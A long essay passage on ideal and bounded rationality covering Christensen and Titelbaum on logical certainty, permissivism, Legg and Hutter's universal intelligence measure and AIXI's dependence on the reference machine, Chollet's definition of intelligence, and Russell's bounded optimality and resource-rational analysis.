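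She might reply that her proof of T also proves that she hasn't made a mistake about T, so she can ignore the drug. But anyone who constructed a faulty proof under the drug would find the same reply just as convincing. Christensen accepts that the immune logician is better placed than someone with a faulty proof, because her reasoning is correct, but he denies that this allows her to ignore strong evidence that it isn't.

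Jordan Howard Sobel thought an ideal reasoner could be certain that she was ideal, partly because a coherent person who doubts her own coherence will accept a bet that she loses if she is coherent. Christensen answers that this isn't a real Dutch book, because logic doesn't guarantee the loss and the bookmaker can be sure of winning only if he knows that she is coherent. A perfect record wouldn't justify certainty either, because someone can reason flawlessly for years and then make a mistake.

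She can't remove the doubt by proving more theorems. If she proves 10,000 and is certain of each, she might conclude that she has been right 10,000 times in a row and must be extremely reliable. Christensen compares this to a driver who reads the fuel gauge, believes it, and concludes that the gauge is accurate because it matches the amount of fuel she believes she has.

An omniscient being might satisfy all three ideals, since it would know that it had made no mistake. But rationality is largely about how to think when one doesn't know everything. Christensen also doubts that a reasoner would be ideally rational if she had no doubts about her own reliability only because she had never thought about it, just as someone who had never considered that her watch might be wrong shouldn't be certain of the time.

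Christensen compares his conclusion to Murphy's Law, the saying that anything that can go wrong will go wrong. If it is possible that a reasoner has made a mistake about a logical truth, then something has already gone wrong, because the reasoner is either ignoring that possibility or unsure of the logical truth. He still regards coherence as an ideal, just as scientists want theories to be both simple and accurate even when they have to trade one against the other.

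We could call the immune logician ideally rational if she does the best anyone could with her evidence, or only if she meets every ideal. Christensen suspects that the difference between these definitions is mostly verbal, but it matters if rationality is the absence of irrationalities, as Sorensen thought. Perfection is then well defined, and the logician can't attain it. If "ideally rational" means "best possible", she may qualify, but only if there is a correct way to weigh the three ideals against each other. Christensen doesn't give one, and he expects the right weighting to be hard to capture in a formal theory.

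In *Rationality's Fixed Point*, Titelbaum argues that mistakes about the requirements of rationality are themselves mistakes of rationality, a claim he calls the Fixed Point Thesis. A detective with misleading evidence can rationally believe that an innocent man is guilty, but Titelbaum denies that anyone can rationally be misled about what rationality requires. He restricts the thesis to truths that we can know without observation, so someone who misreads a rule of rationality on a napkin need not be irrational.

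Titelbaum argues from the Akratic Principle, according to which it is never rational to have a belief or intention while believing that rationality forbids it. Suppose a woman's situation requires her to believe that it will rain, but a brilliant lecturer persuades her that rationality forbids her to believe this. If she believes it anyway, she breaks the Akratic Principle, and if she doesn't, she lacks a belief that she is required to have. So she can't be fully rational while she accepts what the lecturer said.

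Brian Weatherson objects to the principle with the example of Frances, a student whose professors follow Immanuel Kant's view that lying is always wrong and have given her excellent reasons to agree. A man with an axe then comes to her door looking for her flatmate. Weatherson thinks that she should lie to him and should also believe that lying is wrong. Titelbaum replies that the professors' expertise is as much a reason to do what they say as to believe it. Either their testimony changes what rationality requires her to do, or whatever still makes it rational to lie also gives her a reason not to believe them.

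This seems right about rationality, but it doesn't remove Christensen's conflict. His logician can correctly accept that rationality demands certainty of all logical truths and doubt only whether T is one of them, because of evidence about what was in her coffee. Titelbaum also allows that there may be rational dilemmas, situations in which every combination of attitudes has some fault. If the logician is in one, Titelbaum's thesis implies that a false theory of rationality won't get her out of it, but it doesn't imply that there is a way out.

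Titelbaum also explains why we can't drop the demand for logical certainty. Suppose Socrates is human, and we let someone have a credence of 0.9 in "if all humans are mortal, then Socrates is mortal". She could then have a credence of 0.8 that all humans are mortal and only 0.7 that Socrates is. If we excuse her doubt about the logical truth, we also have to excuse this failure to draw an obvious conclusion.

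The two philosophers disagree more directly about whether someone who has reasoned correctly should revise her opinion when something suggests she made a mistake. On Titelbaum's view, when two equally able people disagree about what their shared evidence supports, the one who judged it correctly should keep her opinion. Christensen thinks that good evidence of a mistake should lower even a correct reasoner's confidence. But he also thinks the quality of the actual reasoning matters. If a careful thinker and a muddled one reach the same conclusion and have equal reason to doubt themselves, he counts the careful thinker's confidence as more rational.

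### More than one perfect answer

Even if a reasoner can avoid every fault, there may be more than one way to do so. Christensen defends *uniqueness*, the view that any body of evidence has a single most rational response. *Permissivists* think that more than one response to the same evidence can be rational.

Subjective Bayesians are permissivists of one kind, since they allow two doctors to start from different priors and so reach different answers after the same mammogram. But each doctor still has only one rational answer given her prior. A stronger permissivism holds that a single person could rationally adopt either answer.

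Some philosophers have tried to combine permissivism with a unique ideal. Siscoe discusses a suggestion by David Enoch that one credence may be the most rational while others are still rational enough to be permissible. Elizabeth Jackson similarly suggests that thinking harder about the evidence might improve our everyday beliefs, but that rationality may not require us to think that hard. On these views, people can disagree rationally, but at most one of them has the perfect answer. Siscoe rejects this approach because he thinks "rational" already means "most rational".

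Siscoe's argument leaves open a different possibility, which he sets aside, that two responses tie for most rational. A tie wouldn't stop either from being absolutely rational, just as two doors can both be completely closed. For example, if two identical tins of soup cost the same, taking either is perfectly rational.

A definition of perfect rationality has to allow for equally good reasoners. In the discussion of the number game, casebash first defined perfect rationality as being more rational than any other agent. On that definition, two equally good reasoners would each prevent the other from being perfect. Another commenter suggested "at least as rational as any other agent", and casebash agreed.

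Ties between beliefs are harder to find than ties between choices, but Bowen gives a possible example, adapted from William James. A climber stuck in the Alps has to jump across a chasm. The more confident he is, the better his run-up, and his chance of success always equals his credence that he will succeed. Any credence from 0 to 1 therefore matches the chance, but 0 and 1 tie for most accurate, because each makes the outcome certain and leaves his credence with no error. Being certain of success helps him survive, but this practical advantage doesn't make the belief more accurate.

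One argument against permissivism is that the limits of a permissible range would be unstable. Suppose the evidence permits any credence from 0.6 to 0.8, and a woman whose credence is 0.8 isn't sure where the range ends. She has some reason to think she has gone too far and should move towards the middle. If so, 0.8 wasn't permissible, and we can repeat the argument for each new limit until no range is left. A permissivist can reply that being unsure whether rationality permits a credence doesn't make the credence irrational. The argument also doesn't apply if she knows where the range ends, as the climber does.

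A more serious threat to the phrase "absolutely rational" is that the best responses might be incomparable. Suppose one logician stays certain of T despite the news about the drug, and another lowers her credence to 0.9. The first satisfies logic better and the second satisfies integration better. If they were tied, even a slight improvement in the second logician's response would make it more rational than the first's. But if the ideals have no common measure, she could become slightly more coherent without doing worse in any other respect, and still not be more rational than the first. A tie would leave perfection attainable, though not unique. If the responses are incomparable, neither is at least as rational as the other, so "the most rational response" is undefined even if no response is better than either.

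## Attempts at a universal measure of intelligence

If we could put every reasoner on one scale, we could compare any two of them. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed such a scale in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). It gives any possible agent a number between 0 and 1 that doesn't depend on how well people or other agents perform.

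### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Hutter start from the informal idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in many different environments. An agent chooses actions, and an environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps both coins if she is right. With fair coins she should always guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, she will do better by noticing this and changing her guess.

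The measure adds up the agent's performance in every environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all μ in E

- π is the agent, treated as a complete rule for choosing an action after any history.
- E is the set of all computable environments, which are those that a computer program could simulate. They can involve chance.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ.
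- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes μ on a chosen *reference machine*, a computer that can run any program.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which is smaller when K is larger.

An agent's total reward depends on when we stop counting. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to get 0.9 in every round, while another averages 0.2 for 80 rounds as it explores and then gets 1 in every round. The first is ahead by 90 to 36 after 100 rounds, but behind by 900 to 936 after 1,000. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a cut-off by considering only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. Each environment then determines how much of its reward is available early and how much late.

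A string of a trillion zeros has a low K, because a short program can print it. A typical random string of the same length needs a program about as long as itself. An environment with simple rules also needs only a short program. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that needs 20 bits counts about a thousandth as much as one that needs 10. The weights can't all be equal, because there are infinitely many computable environments.

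Legg and Hutter justify favouring simple environments by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 on an intelligence test should answer 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts judging agents across many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. The appeal matters because the simplest environments contribute most of the score. If our world needs a long program to describe it, an agent could do very well here and still get a low score.

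The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low on Legg and Hutter's measure, because it can play only one game and chess is not among the simplest environments. Legg and Hutter argue that a much cruder agent would score higher by keeping a table of which actions had led to reward and usually repeating the best one. Such an agent would learn easy patterns in almost every environment.

Legg and Hutter's measure applies the ideal standard, because they deliberately left out limits on time, memory and computing power. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent for having a smaller brain. They treat efficiency as a separate question, unlike supporters of bounded optimality, whose standard is the best program that a given machine could run.

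### AIXI

Hutter had already described the agent that gets the highest possible score, which he called AIXI. Its first credences about which environment it is in are the weights 2^(−K). It then repeats three steps:

1. It updates its credences by Bayes' theorem on everything it has seen so far.
2. It works out the expected total reward of every possible plan, averaging over all computable environments.
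3. It takes the first action of the best plan.

AIXI therefore conditionalizes and maximizes expected utility, with reward as its utility. It adds a *universal prior*, which assigns positive weight to every computable environment and usually more to simpler ones. If exactly one universal prior were correct, we could use it to rank any two agents, even if both had coherent credences.

No computer could run AIXI or calculate an agent's exact score. Both require finding the shortest program for an environment, which means knowing which of the shorter programs eventually stop, and no algorithm can work this out in every case. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, point out that a program can only approach the score in the limit, which makes a practical test hard to build. Legg and Hutter had suggested trying agents on a random sample of environments.

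*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) explains that even AIXI scores less than 1 on this scale, because some environments give no reward whatever an agent does. No agent scores 0, because other environments give full reward whatever it does. The lowest score belongs to an agent that avoids reward as skilfully as AIXI pursues it, so the bottom of this scale doesn't mark an absence of intelligence, unlike the zero point Thurstone thought he had found.

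A computable agent can get as close to AIXI's score as we like, just as a player can get as close as we like to 1 in the game that pays 1 − 1/*n*. The agent only has to store a table of what AIXI would do in every situation up to some distant time, although nobody could work out the entries.

### How the ranking depends on the reference machine

A program's length depends on the machine that runs it. One machine may have a built-in instruction for something that takes a hundred bits on another. Legg and Hutter reply that K is nearly the same on all machines, since any machine can run another's programs through a fixed interpreter. Changing machines therefore adds at most the interpreter's length to K. An extra 500 bits hardly matter for a string whose K is a billion, but K is an exponent in the measure, so they can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2^500.

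A much smaller change can reverse a ranking. Suppose there are only two environments, each with a left button and a right button. In the first, pressing left first earns a total reward of 1, and pressing right first earns nothing. In the second, the rewards are swapped. The first press is final, and the agent cannot tell beforehand which environment it is in. Agent A presses left and agent B presses right.

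| | Reward in environment 1 | Reward in environment 2 | Score with weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Score with weights 0.1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Agent B | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

A is far more intelligent than B with the first weights and far less intelligent with the second. The ratio between the weights has changed from 9 to 1/9, a factor of 81. Changing the difference in length between the two programs by seven bits would be more than enough to cause this, since 2^7 is 128, and an interpreter is normally much longer than seven bits.

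The weights matter because the first press is final. An agent that could try both buttons would soon find the right one. Someone predicting a sequence also gets to learn from mistakes, because they see the correct next digit even after a bad guess. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described a way of predicting sequences with a universal prior. On any sequence that a program could produce, his method makes at most a multiple of the sequence's K mistakes, and changing the machine changes this limit only by a constant. Such a result is called an *invariance theorem*. No such theorem was known for AIXI, and Leike and Hutter argued that there can't be one, because an agent that acts may see only the consequences of the actions it chose.

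Their main example is a *dogmatic prior*, which can be built around any computable rule of behaviour, however silly. The prior favours a strict world that gives AIXI exactly the experiences it would otherwise expect as long as it follows the rule, but no reward ever again once it breaks the rule. On a suitable reference machine this world has a very short program, so AIXI might begin by assigning it 100 times as much probability as all its ordinary expectations together. This is still a universal prior, because every computable environment keeps some weight.

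If AIXI breaks the rule, it can expect at most 1/101 of the maximum future reward, since it gets nothing in the strict world. If it follows the rule, it can expect whatever the rule normally earns. It will therefore follow the rule as long as the rule earns more than about 1% of the maximum, and a more extreme prior can make this threshold as low as we like. Experience won't change the 100 to 1 odds, because the strict world looks just like the ordinary one until AIXI breaks the rule.

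Suppose the rule predicts only every third digit correctly. AIXI keeps to it, and so does worse than someone guessing by tossing a coin, who would get half of the digits right. Yet AIXI meets every requirement of ideal inference. Its credences are coherent, its forecasts of what will happen while it follows the rule become accurate, and it always takes the action with the highest expected reward.

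Leike and Hutter conclude that an AIXI built with one reference machine can score close to the minimum on another. They also show that for any computable agent, including one that does nothing, there is a machine on which it scores as close to the maximum as we like. If agents have a fixed lifetime, there is a machine on which they all get the same score.

Without weights, one agent is clearly better than another if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. An agent is *Pareto optimal* if no other agent is better in this sense. Leike and Hutter prove that every agent is Pareto optimal over all computable environments, so this comparison can't rank any agent above another. For any two agents that behave differently, some environment leads both to the first point where they differ, then rewards one forever and gives the other nothing. Agents A and B were a simple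 example. Weights make a ranking possible, but it depends on the machine.

Another standard requires only that an agent's results eventually approach the best possible, on average over time. Tor Lattimore designed an agent that meets this standard in every computable environment, whichever reference machine we use, whereas AIXI does not. But Lattimore's agent has to keep experimenting, even when it expects the experiments to have very bad results. An agent can also meet the standard by falling into a trap it can't escape, because its poor results are then the best still possible.

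### Are some reference machines more natural?

The machines in these proofs are contrived, and Leike and Hutter themselves call them unnatural, so perhaps we could exclude them. Legg and Hutter suggested limiting how complicated the reference machine can be. They expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to the ranking of highly intelligent agents, but they didn't prove it.

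Markus Müller tried to find the natural machines mathematically in 2010. He considered a process that moves at random from one machine to another, more often choosing those that the current machine can simulate with a short program. If this process settled down, the machines it visited most often could reasonably be called natural, but Müller found that it never does.

We could also accept only machines close to some familiar one, meaning that each can run the other's programs with a short interpreter. With the dogmatic prior and a threshold of 1%, the dogmatic machine needs only seven extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. The interpreter that the ordinary machine needs to run the dogmatic machine's programs gets longer as the rule gets more complicated, so a limit on its length would exclude elaborate dogmas more easily than simple ones such as "never press anything". As Leike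 and Hutter point out, we would still have to choose the familiar machine.

Nobody seems to have solved the problem since. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, accepts that the choice of machine may matter in practice. It suggests that the remedy may be to train systems on as much data from interesting sources as possible. That should produce a prior that suits our world, but the prior would then depend on what people find interesting.

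Even without a single natural machine, we could fairly call one agent more intelligent than another if it scores higher on every machine that anyone would call natural. The agent that keeps a table of rewards probably scores higher on all of these machines than an agent that acts at random. But A and B would remain unranked, and so might two capable agents with different strengths.

### Putnam's argument and the no-free-lunch theorems

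Even with an agreed reference machine, no computable agent could learn everything. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in *"Degree of Confirmation" and Inductive Logic* (1963) that every computable method of prediction fails on some computable sequence. For any program that guesses the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s, we can write a second program that runs the first and prints the opposite of each guess. The second program's output is a computable sequence, and the first program guesses every digit of it wrong.

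Suppose a predictor guesses whichever digit has been more common so far, and guesses 0 when they are equal. It starts by guessing 0, so our sequence starts with 1. It then guesses 1, so the next digit is 0. The counts are now equal, so it guesses 0 again and the next digit is 1. The sequence that defeats it is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, which is easy to predict. A better predictor would notice the pattern, but we can construct another sequence in the same way to defeat that predictor too.

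A simple computable predictor always fails on some fairly simple sequence, because the program that prints that sequence is only a little longer than the predictor. Solomonoff's method eventually succeeds on every computable sequence, but only because it is not computable. Some computable predictors are still better than others, since one can succeed on every sequence that another does and on additional ones.

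The *no-free-lunch theorems*, which David Wolpert and William Macready made famous in the 1990s, make all methods of optimisation equal only under a strong assumption. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (François Chollet, 2019) explains that any two methods perform equally well if we average over every possible problem and count each problem equally. The same is true of predicting short sequences. There are 1,024 sequences of ten digits in which each digit is 0 or 1. Any given first nine digits are followed by 0 in one sequence and by 1 in another. If all 1,024 sequences are equally likely, any rule for guessing the tenth digit from the first nine will be right half the time, whether it predicts that patterns will continue or break.

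On this assumption, nine 1s in a row are no evidence about the tenth digit, so nobody could learn from experience. Chollet points out that the problems we meet are different, because the laws of physics make our universe a specialised environment. Legg and Hutter's weights are also far from equal. The theorems therefore don't rule out a measure of general intelligence, but any such measure has to count some problems more than others.

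### Chollet's scope of tasks

Chollet, an AI researcher whose 2019 benchmark led to ARC-AGI-3, wants us to choose those problems openly. He defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills over a stated scope of tasks, taking into account the system's prior knowledge, its experience and how much the new tasks differ from that experience. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

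François Chollet doesn't measure intelligence by skill alone because developers can produce skill with built-in knowledge or huge amounts of practice. OpenAI Five had the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice at the video game Dota 2 and beat some of the best players in the world. When the public could play against it, people who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

Legg and Hutter's measure treats prior knowledge differently from Chollet's. If an engineer built the best responses to a thousand simple environments into an agent, its Legg-Hutter score would rise just as if the agent had found them itself. Chollet would attribute those responses to the engineer's intelligence rather than the agent's.

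Chollet rejects the idea of a single absolute scale. He compares intelligence with physical fitness. People who are good at one sport tend to be good at others, so it makes sense to speak of general fitness, but the fittest person alive couldn't survive on the surface of Venus. Our minds have similar limits. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when they have to find the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule of always going to the farthest point. They can solve navigation puzzles in two dimensions and, less well, in three, but hardly at all in four. An intelligence test that included only tasks people can do would never reveal these limits.

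Chollet's formal definition gives each task a value, and he says that these values are subjective. To measure human-like intelligence, we would give high values to tasks that matter to people and no value to the rest. One objection is that this favours people over any very different kind of mind. Chollet replies that if a system's abilities didn't overlap with ours at all, we wouldn't recognise it as intelligent. That may be true, but such a system might still be intelligent.

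Chollet doesn't claim that his definition is the only correct one. It doesn't entirely avoid the problem of the reference machine, because it too relies on program length and assumes a fixed universal machine. But it has the advantage of stating which tasks count, whereas Legg and Hutter's choice of tasks is implicit in the design of the reference machine.

### The dispute between LeCun and Hassabis

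The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* describes a public argument in December 2025 between two leading AI researchers about whether general intelligence exists. LeCun, who was about to leave Meta, said on a podcast that it does not. He argued that people are highly specialised, even though they feel general. For example, he said, they are terrible at chess compared with computers because they can't remember and search through enough moves.

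Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, as the no-free-lunch theorems suggest. But he said brains and AI models are approximately Turing machines, so in theory they could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He also thought it remarkable that people, who evolved as hunter-gatherers, had invented chess.

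Hassabis is right that people can be general even though they lose to computers at chess, since someone can learn a very wide range of things without being the best at any of them. His argument about Turing machines is weaker, because a cheap computer with unlimited time and memory could also carry out any computation. Being able to run any program also doesn't mean being able to learn anything from data. If a brain works like a Turing machine, Putnam's argument implies that there are computable sequences it would never learn to predict, however much time, memory and data it had.

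In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues deny confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, because they think people have neither. Even if a brain is roughly a Turing machine, they argue, its memory, time and attention are limited, so people can handle only a tiny share of all possible problems. This is surely true of people, but also of every physical system. Almost any computer would count as general if it had unlimited resources, and nothing would if it had to handle every possible problem, so a useful claim about how general people are has to specify a range of tasks.

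Goldfeder and colleagues also write that Magnus Carlsen isn't objectively good at chess, only good by human standards. But "good at chess", like "tall", is relative to a comparison class, and comparing Carlsen with chess programs only changes that class.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that no system could be good at every computable task, because a finite amount of energy divided among infinitely many tasks leaves almost nothing for each. This assumes that each task needs its own effort, but someone who has learned arithmetic can use it for shopping, carpentry and tax returns. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure.

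They propose a different goal, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. A system with this intelligence can learn to beat people at anything people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new skills. They don't say what makes a task useful, so two people could use this measure and still disagree about which system is ahead.

### Universal AI as an endpoint

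Genewein and colleagues keep the idea of a universal scale and describe three levels on it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is about as good as a median person at most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is far better than large groups of experts at almost everything people do. For comparison, they imagine tens of thousands of experts working together on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology. They specify the date because people with better tools can do more, and could eventually build an ASI to solve the problem. The top level, Universal AI, is AIXI.

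The first two levels are explicitly relative to people. Universal AI is meant to be the endpoint of the continuum, which better and better systems could approach but never reach. Genewein and colleagues use the Legg-Hutter score to explain what happens as we judge systems on a wider and wider range of tasks, and say they don't use it literally.

Even in theory, AIXI is the best agent only on average across environments, and a specialised program may well beat it on a particular benchmark. AIXI also starts without any data, so comparing it with a trained language model would be unfair. Genewein and colleagues would instead compare it with the method used to train the model, or give AIXI the same training data first. They expect AIXI to eventually win as the set of tasks gets broader.

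Once we fix a reference machine and decide how to weigh early rewards against late ones, there is a highest possible score. But Genewein and colleagues accept that no way of weighing rewards over time is uniquely correct, and Leike and Hutter call AIXI a relative theory of intelligence because it depends on the reference machine. Different choices give different scales, each with its own highest score. To say that today's systems are moving towards Universal AI, we have to assume that these scales would rank them in much the same order. That seems plausible for systems that improve at nearly everything, but it is less clear when a new system gains some abilities and loses others.

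AIXI also can't model itself as part of the world. It considers only computable environments, and since it isn't computable, none of them contains AIXI or another agent like it. Such problems have led some researchers to other theories, such as logical induction, which tests a reasoner by whether certain betting strategies could exploit its mistakes.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends AIXI's theory to agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. Two copies of such an agent might play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Each copy can treat its own choice as evidence of what the other will choose, and so decide to cooperate. The most general of these agents still initially gives simpler universes more weight,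 so someone has to choose a reference machine for it too.

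## The best a reasoner with limited time and hardware could do

A doctor with ten seconds to decide cannot consider every computable environment, as AIXI does before each action. It might be fairer to compare her with the best her own brain could do in that time. This narrower form of the feasibility standard leaves aside what better hardware could do within the limits of physics.

### Simon's bounded rationality

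In 1955 Herbert Simon, who worked in economics, psychology and AI, objected to economists' assumption that people are perfectly rational. He wanted a kind of rationality that real organisms could have, given what they can find out and compute in their environments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* traces the term "bounded rationality" to a book he published in 1957.

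Simon's best-known proposal was *satisficing*, which means taking the first option that is good enough. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, give the example of someone who has seven gambles to choose from and wants to win at least $5. She may take the second without looking at the other five, because even its smallest payoff is $5.50.

How well satisficing works depends on what counts as good enough, and we can sometimes calculate the best threshold. Suppose a woman is selling a bicycle. Offers are equally likely to fall anywhere between £0 and £100, and each one costs her £2 to get. She should accept the first offer of £80 or more. If she has an offer of £80, the next has a one in five chance of beating it, by £10 on average, so seeking another offer gains her an average of £2, which is what it costs. If each offer cost her £8, the best threshold would be £60.

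This calculation finds the best way to satisfice, but some other method might be better. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian made this criticism in 1995. They wrote in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that Simon's work helped to describe how limited reasoners behave but gave no general account of how to design them.

### Russell's four notions

Russell and Subramanian distinguish four meanings of "rational". A *perfectly rational* agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, given what it has observed so far. It has to work out the best action instantly, so no such agent exists except in trivial environments.

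A *calculatively rational* agent eventually finds the action that was best when it started thinking. A chess program could find the best move by following every line of play to the end of the game, but this might take 10^50 times longer than tournament rules allow, so the program would lose on time.

A *metalevel rational* agent also chooses what to think about. For each move, it finds the best combination of calculation and action, taking into account the time the calculation takes. The statistician I. J. Good called this "type II" rationality. But choosing the best calculation also takes time, and is often harder than choosing a move.

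A *bounded-optimal* agent runs a program that does at least as well overall as any other program its machine could run. It may still play some bad moves and waste time on others.

### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian define an agent function *f* as a rule that gives an action for everything the agent might have perceived so far. When a program *l* runs on a machine *M*, it produces one such function, Agent(*l*, *M*). The value V(*f*, **E**) is the expected utility of behaving according to *f* in a set of environments **E**, each with its own probability. Then:

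- A perfectly rational agent has the function *f* with the highest V(*f*, **E**) of all possible functions.
- A bounded-optimal agent has the program *l* with the highest V(Agent(*l*, *M*), **E**) of all the programs that *M* can run.

The two definitions use the same measure of success and differ only in what they compare. Usually no program for *M* can produce the perfect function, because *M* can't finish the work before the situation changes. Feasibility is therefore a stricter requirement than computability. A function is computable if some program eventually gives the right output, but it is feasible for *M* only if a program running on *M* gives that output on time.

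Suppose *M* is a personal computer with 8 megabytes of memory, and the task is to play tournament chess against human grandmasters. Eight megabytes is 2^26 bits, so the memory can hold 2^(2^26) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Few of them play legal chess, but because the number is finite, at least one must score at least as well as every other. A bounded-optimal player therefore exists here, whereas the number-naming game has no perfect player. This argument does not show which program is optimal, and Russell and Subramanian had not identified it.

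Researchers can identify the best program for simpler tasks, such as sorting mail. A sorting machine has to read the address on each letter before the next one arrives. Suppose it has three reading methods, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and earn an average of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 points per letter. If the next letter always comes after 6 seconds, the machine should use the 5-second method.

If the next letter is equally likely to come at any moment in the next 10 seconds, the 7-second method finishes in time for only 30% of letters and earns an average of 0.21. The 5-second method finishes in time for 50% and averages 0.25. The machine could also run the 2-second method and then the 5-second one, so that it has an answer to fall back on. It then earns 0.2 when the next letter comes between 2 and 7 seconds and 0.5 when it comes later, which also averages 0.25. No other order does better, so more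 than one program is bounded-optimal.

### Resource-rational analysis

The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths apply the same idea to people. The best heuristic for a person, on their account, is the one with the highest value of:

expected utility of the result − expected cost of the thinking

The comparison covers only heuristics that a human brain can carry out. The cost includes the time and attention that a person could have spent on other decisions. Lieder and Griffiths turn this into a research method with five steps:

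1. Describe the problem that people have to solve, and its ideal solution.
2. State which mental operations people can use and what each one costs.
3. Derive the method that makes the best trade-off between accuracy and cost.
4. Compare its predictions with what people do.
5. Revise the assumptions and repeat, or stop if they are already realistic enough.

In the second step, for example, a researcher might assume that people can count and recall memories but can't apply Bayes' theorem directly. Many apparent errors then look more reasonable. One is anchoring, the tendency to estimate a number by starting from a first guess and adjusting it too little. Lieder and Griffiths argue that stopping the adjustment early can be the right choice if each further adjustment takes more time than the extra accuracy is worth, whereas psychologists have usually concluded that people stop thinking too soon.

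### How many samples to draw

*One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) suggests that people often decide by imagining a few possible situations, which the paper calls samples. A driver choosing between a bridge and a tunnel might imagine one pattern of traffic and take whichever route would be faster in it.

Suppose the bridge is faster with probability 0.7. The driver can't look this figure up, but each sample she draws favours the bridge with probability 0.7. She draws *k* samples and follows the majority. She gains 1 point for the right route and loses 1 for the wrong one, and the drive takes 10 units of time. She then faces the same kind of choice between two other routes.

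If she draws one sample, she takes the bridge with probability 0.7 and the tunnel with probability 0.3. Her chance of being right is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, so she earns an average of 0.58 − 0.42 = 0.16 points per decision. With three samples, the majority favours the bridge with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784, and her average rises to about 0.227, but she makes fewer decisions.

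| Samples | Points per decision | Points per unit of time, if a sample takes 5 units | Points per unit of time, if a sample takes 1 unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.160 | 0.0107 | 0.0145 |
| 3 | 0.227 | 0.0091 | 0.0175 |
| 5 | 0.270 | 0.0077 | 0.0180 |
| 7 | 0.299 | 0.0066 | 0.0176 |

If a sample takes 5 units of time, she should draw one per decision. In 15,000 units she would make 1,000 decisions and earn about 160 points. With three samples per decision, she would make 600 decisions and earn about 136 points. If a sample takes 1 unit, five samples are best. An even number is never best. A second sample, for example, either agrees with the first or produces a tie, so two samples are exactly as accurate as one if she settles ties by tossing a coin.

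An ideal reasoner who could compute instantly would take the bridge every time and earn 0.40 points per decision. The driver who draws one sample earns 0.16, which is the best she can do if each sample takes 5 units.

So far we have compared only drivers who fix the number of samples in advance. Bounded optimality requires comparing them with every program the driver could run, including those that stop when the evidence is clear enough. If a sample takes 1 unit of time, a driver who stops as soon as one route is three samples ahead earns about 0.0208 points per unit, more than the 0.0180 in the table. If a sample takes 5 units, stopping after one sample is still better than waiting for a bigger lead. Vul and colleagues also tested such stopping rules and found that the best of them need about as few samples on average as the best rule with a fixed number.

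A probability of 0.7 is also close to the value at which extra samples help most. They add little when one option is almost certain to be right, because one sample is enough to find it, and they don't help at all when the two options are equally likely. Vul and colleagues averaged over all probabilities from 0.5 to 1 and found that one sample was best whenever acting took less than about ten times as long as drawing one.

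Some evidence suggests that people reason like this. In many experiments, people predict which of two options will pay on each trial. They often choose each option about as often as it pays, as they would if they drew one sample each time. They would earn more by always choosing the better option. Vul and colleagues compared 25 such studies and used people's choices to estimate how many samples they drew. The estimates were higher where more money was at stake (correlation 0.61). This fits the theory, but nobody observed the samples directly, and people may have tried harder for more money in some other way.

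Drawing few samples is dangerous when a rare outcome is very bad. In Russian roulette, one of a revolver's six chambers is loaded. Someone who imagines a single outcome before pulling the trigger will imagine an empty chamber five times out of six. Even someone who imagines ten outcomes has about a 16% chance of never imagining the loaded chamber. A program that is best for everyday choices may therefore do terribly in an environment where a few choices carry a small risk of disaster. Vul and colleagues suggest that people may cope by sampling extreme outcomes more often than their probability warrants, which would also explain why people overestimate how common such outcomes are.

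### What counts as the machine

The best program also depends on which of the reasoner's limits we hold fixed. Lieder and Griffiths treat a person's limits as fixed when working out the best heuristic, and would repeat the analysis if those limits changed substantially, for example through exhaustion. But they also recommend training and "cognitive prostheses" such as navigation systems, which are meant to change what a person can do.

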